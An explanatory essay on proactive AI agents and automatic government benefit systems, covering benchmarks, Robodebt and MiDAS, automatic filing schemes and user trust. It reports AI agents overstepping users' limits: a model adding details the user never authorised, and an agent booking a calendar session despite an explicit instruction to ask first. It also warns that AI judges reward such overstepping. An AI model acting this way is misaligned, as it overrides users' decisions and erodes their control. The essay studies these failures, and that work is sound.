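Xie and colleagues found that many models were good at helping or at keeping quiet, but not at both. Some also got worse as a session went on. Gemini-3-Flash correctly handled 96% of the turns that needed no help at the start of a conversation, but only 73% by about the sixtieth turn. A model that the researchers trained for the task lost much less accuracy and scored above 80% overall both on turns that needed help and on turns that didn't.

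In the calendar test, an agent could notice an event and still take the wrong action. When a user wrote that he would no longer attend an activity, GPT-5.1 removed him from the list of participants but left the activity in his calendar. GPT-5.1 raised false alarms 24% of the time, far less often than DeepSeek-V3.2, but it got the whole calendar right in only 27% of cases, compared with 91% for people. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's false alarms fell by more than half when the instructions made it consider whether any response was needed.

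Newer models do better, but they still tend to do too much. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) created email accounts, calendars and wallets for 50 invented people and had 20 experts judge 8,000 responses from ten models. The experts accepted 73% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 70% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far.

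In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that, and the expert accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the expert marked this as excessive. The user hadn't agreed to share those details, even though they may well have been useful.

HALO also shows why a low miss rate means little by itself. Qwen3.8-27B was never wrongly silent because it was hardly ever silent, and the experts accepted only 55% of its responses. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrongly silent 7% of the time but did much better overall. Models that looked up more information before responding also tended to score higher. One expert judged each response, and the experts had broadly similar backgrounds, so other people might judge the responses differently.

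Agents can also do too little. Oh and colleagues tested agents over seven to ten simulated days in an environment called Proactivity-Gym, where some simulated users wanted the agent to carry out certain tasks without further approval. In 77% of the cases where the user expected this, the agent never made a valid attempt. Claude Opus 5 made no valid attempt in 46% of them. Across all tasks, Claude Opus 5 went exactly as far as the user wanted only 52% of the time.

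These findings are compatible. The models in HALO mostly sent reminders, often too soon, while those in Proactivity-Gym often failed to finish work the user had given them. Making an agent act more readily or less readily in every situation would reduce one fault and worsen the other.

### Why a good score is not a benefit

Test scores don't show whether an agent leaves people better off, partly because of how the tests define need. ProAgentBench counts a person as needing help when they open an AI tool. Someone who has never heard of housing benefit won't open one to ask about it, so telling them about it would count as a false alarm, even though this is arguably the kind of help most worth giving unasked.

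Most of these tests also replay a recording or restart the scenario each time. HALO resets the invented person's accounts before every decision, so an agent's tenth interruption counts no more than its first. The test therefore doesn't account for people getting tired of the agent and switching it off.

Tang and colleagues note that an agent can predict trouble accurately and still make things worse by stepping in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 tasks would fail without help. An agent flags all 20, along with another 20 that would have succeeded. Its help rescues five of the failing tasks but spoils eight of the others, so 23 tasks fail instead of 20.

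Satisfaction is weak evidence too. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent for smart glasses. Of the 20 people who tried it, 85% were satisfied and willing to use it in daily life. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they caught more buses or made better purchases. The share of suggestions that users accept is no better a measure. An agent can raise it by approaching only people who accept everything, or by making its suggestions hard to refuse. The agent also learns nothing from the times it stayed silent, because users don't report help they never received.

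### Leaving some people out at random

Measuring the benefit requires knowing what would have happened without the agent. The usual way to find out is to leave a randomly chosen group of people alone, as in the Pennsylvania food assistance trial.

Suppose an agency's system finds 10,000 households for which it would file a claim. The agency picks 1,000 of them by lottery and does nothing for them for six months, while the system files for the rest. After six months, 70% of the households it filed for are receiving the benefit, as are 30% of the others, who claimed by themselves. The system's effect is therefore 40 percentage points. Measuring only the first group would overstate this effect as 70 points.

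The lottery matters because the two groups are otherwise alike. If the agency compared households that accepted its help with households that refused it, it would be comparing people who wanted the benefit with people who may not have. For the same reason, it should count everyone in the group it acted for, including those who later withdrew.

The agency should also compare the harms, including demands for repayment, complaints, lost entitlement to other benefits, and hours spent putting things right. Detecting rare harms takes many filings. If 1,000 filings lead to no serious debt, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. If a serious debt costs $30,000, such debts alone could cost an average of up to about $90 per filing.

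Leaving eligible people without money is hard to defend if the agency already knows that the system works. If it doesn't know, acting for everybody is also an experiment, but the agency learns nothing from it because there is no comparison group. The agency can also limit the harm to people left out. If staff can handle only 2,000 households a month, a lottery can decide who goes first, and those still waiting can serve as the comparison. Or the agency could send the comparison group a letter instead of nothing, which would show how much more filing for people achieves than informing them. The 2026 paper *Sensing What Surveys Miss* describes a comparison of this kind among 89 patients filling in health forms. It reports that explanations that appeared unprompted cut the time needed by 18% compared with help buttons that patients had to press.

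A personal assistant can apply the same idea to one person through a micro-randomised trial, which repeatedly randomises whether that person gets help at a given moment. Louie and Converse (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, did this for five weeks with 25 students practising therapy on simulated patients. They varied whether the students received AI feedback and whether the students reflected on single remarks or on the whole session. Feedback combined with reflection on single remarks worked best. The students valued comparing the AI's suggestions with their own answers, so the benefit depended on how they used the help.

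This method suits small, frequent acts, such as reminders, whose effects soon fade. It doesn't suit the tenant's claim, because once the assistant has filed it, the tenant can't go back to having no claim. For acts like that, developers have to compare different people instead.

Random choices also make an agent's records more useful later. Suppose an assistant filed in one in ten borderline cases, chosen at random, and recorded that probability. Its developer can estimate the effect of filing in all of them by counting each filed case ten times. If the assistant never filed in such cases, the developer can't calculate that effect from its records.

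### How automated mistakes spread

Few good records exist of large automated systems making mistakes while acting to help people. The best-documented failures come from systems that acted against people by accusing them of fraud or of owing money. These cases show how an automated mistake spreads and why it can be hard to stop, but not how often an action meant to help goes wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid welfare recipients. Welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly figures, so the system divided a person's yearly income by 26. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The system would count A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those without work, and flag the student for concealing income. The student would then have to prove otherwise, sometimes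 with payslips from years before.

Before automation, staff investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. The new system soon handled about that many a week. Early in the program, the government acknowledged that about one in five people contacted owed nothing once they had explained their income. That figure understates the problem, because many people couldn't find their payslips or paid without disputing the debt. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

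Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. From 2017, a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averages didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so the decisions went unpublished and applied only to the people who had brought the cases. Averaging continued until November 2019.

The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the unpaid debts and, in 2020, pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after a royal commission had exposed what officials knew, it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission also heard evidence linking the scheme to suicides. No refund can undo that harm, and a figure like *H* = $400 would not have included it.

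In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that accused people of fraud. It too sometimes spread people's earnings evenly over weeks when they hadn't worked. When it found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

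An early review of about 22,000 of the automated findings showed that 93% were wrong. After reviewing all the findings, the agency reversed about 85% of some 40,000 that the computer had made alone, and still reversed 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. These percentages are of the people accused, not of everyone who claimed unemployment benefit. The state refunded about $21 million, and a judge approved a further $20 million settlement in 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings had stopped.

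Both systems applied one bad assumption to everybody and left the people affected to discover and prove the mistake. MiDAS also treated a failure to reply as an answer. A helpful agent could easily do all of this. Suppose a housing agency pays rent support automatically and estimates each tenant's income by averaging the year's wages. A seasonal worker who earns most of their income in summer might get too little support in winter and too much in summer. Tenants who receive too little have a reason to complain, but few will question a payment that seems generous, so overpayments could continue for years before the agency noticed and asked for the money back.

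## Choosing between telling, offering, preparing and doing

A housing agency that averages a seasonal worker's wages would do less harm if it sent the worker a filled-in form to check before paying. The calculation would still be wrong, but the worker, who knows how much their wages differ between January and July, could correct it. The harm a mistake does depends partly on how the agent helps, so an agent with good reason to help still has to decide how much to do itself.

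### Five forms of help

For the tenant's housing benefit, the choices look like this:

| Form | What it saves the tenant | What it risks | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the tenant about the benefit | Finding out that it exists | The tenant means to claim and never does | Claiming is easy, or the agent knows too little to do more |
| Offer to deal with the claim | Working out where to start | The tenant misses the question, or says yes without knowing what it involves | The tenant may not want the benefit, or the claim needs private information |
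| Prepare the claim for one confirming step | Nearly all the paperwork | The tenant confirms it without reading it | The agent has most of the facts, and a mistake would be hard to fix later |
| File it and leave time to undo it | Everything except reading a notice | The tenant never sees the notice | Nearly everyone in this position wants the claim, and withdrawing it costs nothing |
| File it outright | Everything | Nobody can correct a mistake | Waiting would lose the benefit, and the tenant has agreed to this beforehand |

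Under Tang and colleagues' four modes, filing a claim would count as "act" whether or not anyone can withdraw it later. But an agent should be much more confident before it files a claim that nobody can withdraw.

Doing more for people doesn't always intrude on them more. An agency can pay a tenant using records it already holds, while an assistant that only prepares a claim may have to type the tenant's income into someone else's website.

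Telling, offering and preparing all leave the person something to do, even if only to read a notice, and many people won't do it. Much of the difference between real schemes is in what they leave the person to do.

### One box to tick

*Reducing Administrative Barriers Increases Take-up of Subsidized Health Insurance Coverage* compares telling with preparing. Ericson, Layton and colleagues worked with the Massachusetts marketplace for subsidised health insurance, where people must first show that they qualify and then choose a plan. Only about half of those who qualify choose one.

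The experiment covered 43,000 households that had qualified but not enrolled straight away. A summary by the research network J-PAL, *The Effect of Behavioral Nudges via Mailed Letters on Subsidized Health Insurance*, gives the results:

| What the household received | Enrolled, all households | Enrolled, those who could get a free plan |
|---|---|---|
| The usual reminder emails | 30.4% | 27.3% |
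| Emails and a general reminder letter | 31.7% | No measurable change |
| Emails and a letter with the household's own prices | 32.7% | No measurable change |
| Emails, the letter with prices, and a form with a box to tick for each plan | 33.6% | 33.4% |

People could enrol by ticking a box on the form and posting it in the prepaid envelope provided. Among those who could get a free plan, the form raised enrolment by 6.1 percentage points, and they also stayed insured for longer. But people who had to pay a premium still had to set up payments after ticking the box, and among them the form did no better than the letter with prices.

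Preparing therefore helped most when it covered every step of the job. If an assistant fills in the tenant's whole claim but leaves the tenant to get a letter from the landlord, it saves the tenant an hour of typing, but the claim may still never be made.

According to McIntyre, one of the researchers, producing the same increase by cutting premiums would have cost about $6 million in subsidies. Even so, two-thirds of the people who could have had free insurance by ticking a box and posting a form didn't take it. Some will have had other insurance, and some probably never opened the envelope. In the state's earlier programme, automatic enrolment had brought in about a third of new members. The rules were different, so the two effects aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a single remaining step can still keep many people out.

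### From a birth to a payment

A birth is a good occasion to act without being asked, because an official records it within days or weeks, nearly every family qualifies for some payment, and few parents would turn the money down.

In Estonia, the process begins when parents register the birth and name the child. That entry in the population register alerts the Social Insurance Board, which works out what the family can claim and offers it to them, according to ERR News' *Parents no longer have to apply for family benefits*. The offer arrives by email, and the parent has to accept it in the board's online portal, according to the hospital website keskhaigla.ee. The board then pays. ERR News' headline slightly overstates the change, since the board prepares the claim but the parent still has to confirm it.

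The service saved time for parents of newborns, who had been sorting through several different benefits. It could hardly have raised take-up. According to an account published by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, 97% of parents already applied for family benefits before the service began in 2019.

The register doesn't hold everything the Estonian Social Insurance Board needs to know. Estonia pays family benefits only if parent and child really live in the country, and the board warns that a registered address isn't enough. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the board later cancelled child benefits for nearly 3,000 children, most of them living abroad. Many of these families may have left after the payments started, so a check at birth wouldn't have caught them. The board knows from a birth certificate when to start paying, but it may receive nothing when a family moves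 abroad.

Estonia makes the opposite mistake more likely for foreigners with temporary residence permits. Their benefits stop when the permit expires, and they have to apply again after renewing it, so a family that forgets loses money it is entitled to.

Estonia's Family Benefits Act, published in Riigi Teataja, also covers stillbirths. The board must confirm a stillbirth through the health information system and then notify the parent of the right to a childbirth allowance and parental benefit. Few people would want to fill in a form at such a time, or to receive the message the board sends to everyone else. An agent that used one template for every birth would serve these parents badly.

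Austria goes further and has paid its family allowance without waiting for a reply since May 2015. The registry office enters the birth in the central civil register, which passes the data to the tax authority. Software there checks the conditions, and if the family meets them all, the authority writes to the parents and starts paying. If something is missing, such as a bank account number, the authority asks for it. The notes to the draft law, Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, limit payment without an application to births where every condition is met and all the necessary civil-status data are there. Everyone else still has to apply. Even when payment is automatic, parents must report later changes and repay any allowance they weren't entitled to.

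Germany is copying this cautiously. The cabinet has approved a draft law under which the family benefits office could pay child benefit after a birth without an application, but only if it has no doubts about the claim and already has the family's bank details. According to the Bundesregierung's *Sprechzettel für den Regierungssprecher*, the first stage would start in spring 2027 with newborns who have an older sibling already receiving the benefit, and first-time parents would follow in a later stage.

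An assistant could follow the same rule. If it has every fact it needs from a reliable source, it can do more by itself. If a fact is missing, it should go back to asking, but only for that fact.

### Filing a return for someone who doesn't file

Canada pays many benefits through the tax system, so people who don't file a return can miss out even if they owe no tax. The parliamentary budget officer estimates that automatic filing could give the average non-filer more than C$2,000 a year, according to CFJC Today's *Automatic tax filing could give the average non-filer more than $2K per year* (2026).

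To make tax filing easier, the Canada Revenue Agency has let eligible people file by phone, online or on a short paper form through its SimpleFile services since 2018. But only 3% to 11% have taken up the offer, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Simple on Paper, Complex in Practice*.

In October 2025 the Canadian government announced automatic federal benefits starting with the 2026 tax year, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Automatic Tax Filing Consultation Report*. Petit (2025) writes in *Automatic Tax Filing* that the agency will put pre-filled returns in people's online accounts and file them automatically for about a million people on lower incomes, rising to about 5.5 million for the 2028 tax year. The first automatic returns are due in 2027 because people file after the tax year ends.

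The number of returns filed depends largely on what happens when people don't reply. According to refdesk.ca, people will have 90 days to make changes. Knowledge Bureau (2026) describes a stricter process, in which people have to review and approve the return online within a limited time. If the agency waits for approval and people respond at the highest rate SimpleFile achieved, it would file about 110,000 of every million returns it prepares. If it files whenever nobody objects, it would file nearly all of them, including those with errors.

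Some would be wrong, because the agency doesn't know everything about a family. A woman who moved in with her partner in August may still be single in the agency's records. The agency could pay her benefits at the single rate for months and then ask for the difference back. Knowledge Bureau warns of repayments after this kind of change. Someone who hasn't opened their online tax account for years is unlikely to spot the mistake within 90 days.

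Laurin (2026), in *Automatic Tax-Filing is No Panacea*, argues that the plan is mainly a convenience for very poor people who already file. The C.D. Howe Institute, where Laurin works, estimates that about 1.2 million people were unlikely to file in 2023, often because of distrust or worries about informal income. The criticism of the plan's reach is fair, although the budget officer's estimate suggests that each non-filer it did reach could gain a lot. Informal income is also a reason to be careful about filing for these people. If someone cleans houses for cash, a return built from official records would leave out that income, and the agency would have filed a false return in the cleaner's name.

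Austria's automatic tax refund is easier to defend. According to the Landwirtschaftskammer Oberösterreich's *Automatische Steuergutschrift vom Finanzamt*, the tax office works out some refunds without a return, and anyone who thinks they are owed more has five years to file one. The office then decides on that return and cancels the automatic assessment. People lose very little when the office acts first, because they can still file as they could before. The main danger is that somebody who could have claimed work expenses sees €90 arrive, assumes it is everything they are owed, and never claims the rest.

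### Why Dutch law stops before the application

The Dutch lower house passed a law on proactive services on 29 September 2026, as Enneking (2026) reports in *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening*. It still needs the Senate's approval to take effect. The law would let municipalities and the two national social insurance agencies search personal data, including tax authority data, to find people who may be missing out on a benefit. They could then contact these people and help them prepare a claim, but the people would still have to apply themselves.

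The government justifies the law by how much money people leave unclaimed. About 35% of people entitled to general social assistance weren't getting it in 2021, according to the explanatory memorandum, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2025). For the state pension, the figure was 0.04%. One of the worst cases is a supplement for people whose other benefits leave them below the minimum income. An estimated 68% of eligible people on the benefit for those disabled from a young age didn't get the supplement. The agency that pays the supplement was already paying these people their disability benefit every month.

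Members of parliament asked the government to promise that people wouldn't have to repay money because of mistakes in forms that officials had filled in. The government replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026) that contacting people can't lead to repayments, because it happens before they apply and gives them no right to anything. Applicants could check the pre-filled details, and the ordinary rules would then apply.

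A person who confirms a form in effect vouches for it, even if an official supplied the wrong income and the person reasonably assumed that the government knew the right figure. When an AI agent prepares a claim, its user likewise takes responsibility for the agent's work. If the agent isn't sure of a figure, it should say so beside the figure so that the user doesn't have to work out which of thirty boxes is doubtful.

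The law also bars agencies from investigating or penalising people with data that others supplied for outreach, though agencies can still use their own records as before. In September an opposition member, Edgar Mulder, proposed allowing the supplied data to be used for enforcement. The minister advised against it because outreach and enforcement have different purposes, according to 1848.nl's *Appreciatie amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder ter vervanging van nr. 37* (2026). People can also object to the use of their data for outreach, and the agencies must then stop using it.

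Telling people about a benefit can also harm those who don't qualify. Someone who hears that they may qualify, spends an evening on the form and is rejected is worse off than if nobody had written. The minister, Aartsen, didn't expect tax data to lead to more payments, but thought it would keep some people with too much income or savings from being contacted by mistake.

### Renewing Medicaid from existing data

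In the US, Medicaid members have to show regularly that they still qualify. Federal rules require states to look first at data they already have, such as wage records. If the data show that someone qualifies, the state renews their coverage and tells them, and they don't have to do anything. If not, it sends a form, pre-filled for most people, and allows at least 30 days to return it. Someone who doesn't reply can lose coverage for a "procedural" reason, meaning the state never established whether they qualified. For most members, the state must look again without a new application if they return the form within 90 days of losing coverage.

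States largely stopped removing people from Medicaid during the pandemic and began again in April 2023. By September 2024, about 25 million people had lost coverage, according to the health research organisation KFF, 69% of them (around 17 million) for procedural reasons. Some of these people had found other insurance and saw no point in replying, but others still qualified. Over the same period, states renewed coverage for about 56 million people, roughly 61% of them using existing data.

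In 2023 federal officials found that automatic renewal systems in about 30 states were wrongly checking eligibility by household instead of by person. Children qualify at higher incomes than adults, so a mother could earn too much for her own coverage but not for her son's. The system should then have renewed the son's coverage. Instead it sent the family a form, and if nobody returned it, the son lost his insurance too. States had to restore coverage for nearly half a million people, many of them children.

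States will soon depend on these data checks even more. From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or earn at least $580 a month, unless they are exempt, though the federal government can give a state more time to start. The law requires states to use reliable information such as payroll data where possible before asking people for proof. States are preparing to check wage records and food assistance files, along with medical claims, which can show that someone is too ill to work.

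The Congressional Budget Office expects about 2.9 million people to lose health coverage in 2034 because they neither meet the work requirement nor qualify for an exception. It expects another 2.8 million to lose coverage because of the extra steps, even though they meet the requirement or qualify for an exception, according to *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office’s health insurance coverage projections*. When Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, its data check excused most people from reporting, but more than 18,000 still lost coverage within months. A later survey found that over 95% of the people the policy targeted were already meeting the requirement or should have been exempt.

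The data are much better at showing that someone qualifies than that they don't. If wage records show that a shop assistant earned $2,400 last quarter, or $800 a month, the state can safely renew. If they show no wages, the person may be out of work, but they may also drive for a delivery app, have started a job last month, or be caring for a disabled parent. A state could reasonably renew without asking in the first case and write to the person in the second, with a human phoning them if letters go unanswered.

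An assistant should treat the tenant's records the same way. Payslips that show income below the limit are good evidence for a claim. But if the assistant finds no rent payments, it shouldn't conclude that the tenant pays no rent, because the tenant may pay in cash.

### A forgotten invoice

In one of OpenAI's examples, the dot prepared an invoice that the user had forgotten, then sent it after the user approved.

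Preparing the invoice for the user to send seems the right choice here. Only telling the user about it would leave most of the work undone, and they have already forgotten it once. Sending it would save them only a few more seconds, and they may know something that isn't in the email. They may have promised the client a discount over lunch, or the client may have just lost a parent and the invoice can wait a week. It makes sense to let the user check first, because a day's delay rarely matters and they can't take back an invoice once the client has read it.

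The confirmation step should show who will get the invoice, the amount, and where the agent found the number of hours, so that the user can judge whether to send it. If the user must open three attachments to check these details, they will probably approve the invoice without checking.

The best choice could change over time. Someone who sends the same client the same invoice every month might tell the agent to send it on the first of each month, after giving them a day to stop it. The agent would still need approval for a new client or a different amount.

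### One seat left

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's morning flight at 1 a.m., and the next flight has one seat left. The traveller is asleep. In a simulated example Oh and colleagues built to test agents, the agent prepares a rebooking overnight, gets the user's approval in the morning and then books. That is sensible if there are plenty of seats, but here the last one may be taken before the traveller wakes.

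Booking it isn't obviously right either. The traveller may prefer to take the train, or to stay at home if the meeting can move online. Booking can also lose them a refund, which US passengers are owed when an airline cancels their flight, but generally not if they accept another flight instead. US airlines must let people cancel or hold a booking free for 24 hours, but only if they book at least a week before departure, so the rule wouldn't cover this booking.

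The agent should first look for a way to keep the seat without committing the traveller. The airline may already have moved them to the later flight, or may agree to hold the seat. If it does neither, the agent should call the traveller, because a silent notification is unlikely to wake them at that hour.

If the traveller doesn't answer, the agent should book only if they agreed to this beforehand, for example by saying "get me there by noon, for up to $500". A refundable fare then lets them decide in the morning. If an ordinary seat costs $300 and a refundable one $380, the refundable seat costs less on average when there is more than about a 21% chance that the traveller won't want it. At 21%, the traveller pays the $380 only 79% of the time, which averages about $300.

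Without such an agreement, the agent should have the booking ready and keep trying to reach the traveller. Some travellers will lose a seat this way, but others will avoid a ticket they didn't want. OpenAI's products handle purchases in roughly this way. According to Ortiz, purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet require the user's approval.

### Telling people what happened

After an agent acts, its notice is the person's main protection, so the notice has to reach them. Michigan's fraud questionnaires often didn't reach people because the state sent them to online accounts they no longer used. An agency that pays automatically could write to the address it has and also put a clear name on the bank transfer, since people look at their bank balance.

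A useful notice to the tenant might read: "I claimed housing benefit for you at 9:14 this morning. I told the housing office that you earn $1,900 a month and live alone, and I sent them your March payslip. They should decide within three weeks. To withdraw the claim, tap here." This gives the tenant the facts most likely to be wrong, which a message like "Good news, I've sorted out your rent!" would leave out.

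Ortiz reports that OpenAI is adding a view that lets users see, stop or redirect what their dots are doing in the background. This helps users who look at it, but it can't replace a message about anything important, because a user who doesn't know that the agent has filed a claim has no reason to check.

### An undo that people will use

People will live with a mistake if fixing it is more trouble than it's worth. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent acts for 1,000 people and makes a mistake for 100 of them that costs each $30. If undoing it takes an hour on the phone, and people value that hour at $50, none of them will bother. They lose $3,000 in total, and the agent records 1,000 successes. If undoing it takes one tap, which people might value at $1, all 100 will do it if they notice the mistake. The total loss then falls to $100, and the agent learns about every mistake.

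Undoing an agent's action should be much less trouble for the person than the harm a wrong action would do. For small harms, a tap or a one-word reply should be enough. The agent should also do the work of reversing what it did. If it filed a claim for a tenant in ten minutes, it shouldn't leave the tenant to withdraw the claim by post.

An agent can delay acts that it can't reverse. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, rather than recalling it from someone's inbox. A pause like this is the only way to undo sending anything another person will read, including the details on a benefit claim. If the assistant withdraws the tenant's claim later, the housing office still knows the tenant's income.

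The time limit for undoing an action should depend on when people are likely to notice it. British employees who opt out of a workplace pension within a month get all their contributions back, and many will have seen a payslip by then. But if the first sign of a wrong benefit award is a letter from the tax office a year later, a one-month limit would help little. Austria's five-year limit is better suited to an annual tax refund.

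### Signs that the form was wrong

The clearest sign that an agent should have done less is that people undo what it did. How soon they undo it helps explain what went wrong. People who undo an act within minutes saw the notice and disliked what the agent had done, while those who undo it months later probably found out some other way because the notice failed.

An agent can also do too little. If tenants open prepared claims and abandon them at the same question, the agent should deal with that question or ask it separately. If people keep replying "yes, obviously" to an offer, the agent would save them a message by preparing the thing without offering first.

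A tenant who confirms a three-page claim in four seconds hasn't checked it, so the confirmation protects nobody. The assistant could ask for one fact only the tenant knows, such as whether anyone else has moved in. Answering takes a few seconds and might catch the mistake most likely to cause a debt.

Most unhappy people never complain, so a few complaints may reflect a larger problem. An agency should look at complaints and reversals separately for groups on whom its records are likely to be poor, such as seasonal workers or recent immigrants. If 1% of all households reverse a payment but 12% of seasonal workers do, the agency could keep paying most households automatically and send seasonal workers a form to check. It should also decide before it starts how many reversals would make it stop, because officials who have announced a success may find reasons to wait for more evidence.

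## Predicting the effect on trust

Suppose the tenant wakes up to find that the assistant has filed the housing benefit claim overnight and got every figure right. The tenant might be impressed and still cut off the assistant's access to their email. That would make sense, because the tenant is judging three different things:

- Competence: can the assistant do the job properly? A correct claim is good evidence that it can.
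- Loyalty: whose side is it on? A correct claim is weak evidence here, because an agent that works partly for its maker could file one too.
- Control: does the tenant still decide what happens? The overnight claim suggests that the assistant may act before the tenant has had a say.

Jo and colleagues use a similar division for AI in benefits systems. They distinguish competence, benevolence (good intentions towards the user) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). An agent that means well but breaks a promise to ask first has benevolence without integrity. A sense of control isn't strictly trust in the agent, but people who lose it may stop using an agent they otherwise think well of. As *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out, most research on trust in AI concerns systems that recommend or inform. When a system acts, the user also has to judge whether it should have acted at all.

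### Wanting the last word

Mihale-Wilson studied how 305 people reacted to AI assistants with different amounts of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted mild steering but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, including some that they didn't see as reducing their autonomy. So asking people only whether an action would limit their freedom won't predict all of their resistance. They might also resist because they expect mistakes, dislike how much the assistant has to know about them, or want the last word even on small things, like the father in Enoch's salt example.

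In written answers to an American survey, many people also wanted a person to stay involved or make the final decision, but were otherwise happy for the AI to do most of the work. The survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), asked 289 adults who had used AI to judge tasks from nine areas of life. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling.

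People may want to be asked first even when the assistant understands them very well. In a South Korean experiment, six people each spent about two and a half hours in a rented flat with a voice assistant that another participant was secretly operating. The operators watched on camera and could control the lights, blinds and television without saying anything, but they always asked first. One user was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He said this was exactly what he wanted, but he didn't want the assistant to do it without his permission.

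Users in the flat also turned down suggestions they liked because the moment was wrong, and wanted to hear them again later. It is reasonable to read a "no" about closing the blinds as "not now", but not to read a considered refusal of a benefit that way. The assistant spoke up unprompted about 30 times a session, and nobody reported being annoyed, but a single paid visit can't show how people would feel about 30 questions every evening for a month. Nobody in the flat tried an assistant that acted without asking, so they may have overestimated how much they would mind one.

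Preferences also vary between people. In *Balancing automation and control*, Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) had 451 employees fill in a business travel request with a chatbot that either acted automatically or asked for confirmation first. Both this difference and the employees' age affected their overall perceptions of the chatbot. Letting each user choose a setting is therefore safer than applying one rule to everybody.

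### Help that makes people feel less capable

Unasked help can also lower people's confidence in themselves. In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) had 92 people imagine writing code with an AI tool. In one version, the user noticed that the work was going slowly and asked the tool to take over. In the other, the tool detected the slow progress and offered to take over. On seven-point scales, the unasked offer increased people's loss of confidence in their own competence from 3.45 to 4.21 and reduced their satisfaction with the tool from 4.23 to 3.14. The loss of confidence was greater among people who said they knew a lot about AI.

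People who got the unasked offer were also less willing to use the tool, but by the study's own estimates the loss of confidence accounts for only about a seventh of that drop. Another difference between the two versions was whether the user could review the code. The user who asked for help chose not to review it, whereas the tool that offered help said the user would not be able to. People may have minded losing that check more than they minded the offer.

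Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, avoided this problem. In their first experiment, 761 American workers imagined preparing a client presentation with help from either a colleague or ChatGPT. These are the average scores for how far the help threatened their view of themselves:

| Helper | Help they asked for | Unasked help |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
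| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

People found unasked help from ChatGPT no more threatening than unasked help from a colleague. They found the colleague's help less threatening only when they had asked for it, perhaps because asking a colleague for a favour is a normal part of working together. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the tool again.

In a second experiment with 571 workers, a PowerPoint assistant either responded to a request, offered to draft some ideas, or attached a draft it had made. The threat scores were 2.47, 2.93 and 2.84, and the difference between the offer and the finished draft could easily be due to chance. Harari and Amir conclude that adding a confirmation step may not be enough to make unasked help welcome. But the user could ignore the draft, and in the four-mode scheme the tool was assisting, not acting. The result therefore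 doesn't show that filing the tenant's claim would be no worse than asking first.

The threat depends on who is better at the task and how much the task matters to the person. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) found in an experiment with 199 software developers that unasked help threatened people only when the agent was more competent than they were. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment with 135 people that unasked help was more threatening in tasks tied to their identity.

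Few tenants pride themselves on filling in benefit forms, so unasked help with one is probably less threatening than unasked edits to a novelist's chapter. A tenant who takes pride in managing without state support might still find it very threatening. AI models now outperform most people at many tasks, so users may also feel like the more capable partner in fewer of them. An assistant could reduce the risk of threatening users by waiting to be asked in areas they care about and taking more initiative with chores.

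### Doing the right thing without permission

Oh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that correct work can damage trust. They showed 30 students and professionals records of agents at work over a simulated week. In one record, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding review sessions to the calendar. On Day 2 the agent asks, and on Day 3 the user repeats the instruction. On Day 4 the agent adds a session without asking. The slot is free, the session is useful and the agent reports exactly what it did.

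On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, and rose by only 1.27 when it returned to respecting them. In a sequence where the agent behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the agent's final action as appropriate, at 4.71.

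These participants read about someone else's calendar, and they all knew AI agents well. The agent had also broken an explicit instruction, which is worse than acting when the user has said nothing. The study is therefore best read as evidence about integrity. If an assistant has told the tenant that it will ask before filing, breaking that promise will probably reduce the tenant's trust more than a successful claim increases it.

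Developers who use AI judges to test for an effect on trust may miss it. When Oh and colleagues had AI models rate agents on trust, the ratings mostly followed how well the agents did the work. Claude Opus 5 scored 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, though it went as far as the user wanted only about half the time. An agent trained to get high ratings from such judges could learn that overstepping is acceptable as long as the work is good.

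### Choosing the moment

Microsoft's Clippy is the best-known example of unwelcome help. The animated paperclip arrived with Office 97 and popped up with remarks such as "It looks like you're writing a letter." Horvitz's group had built a prototype that estimated what each user needed and how skilled they were, but Microsoft shipped a simpler rule-based system. The company turned Clippy off by default in 2001 and later removed it.

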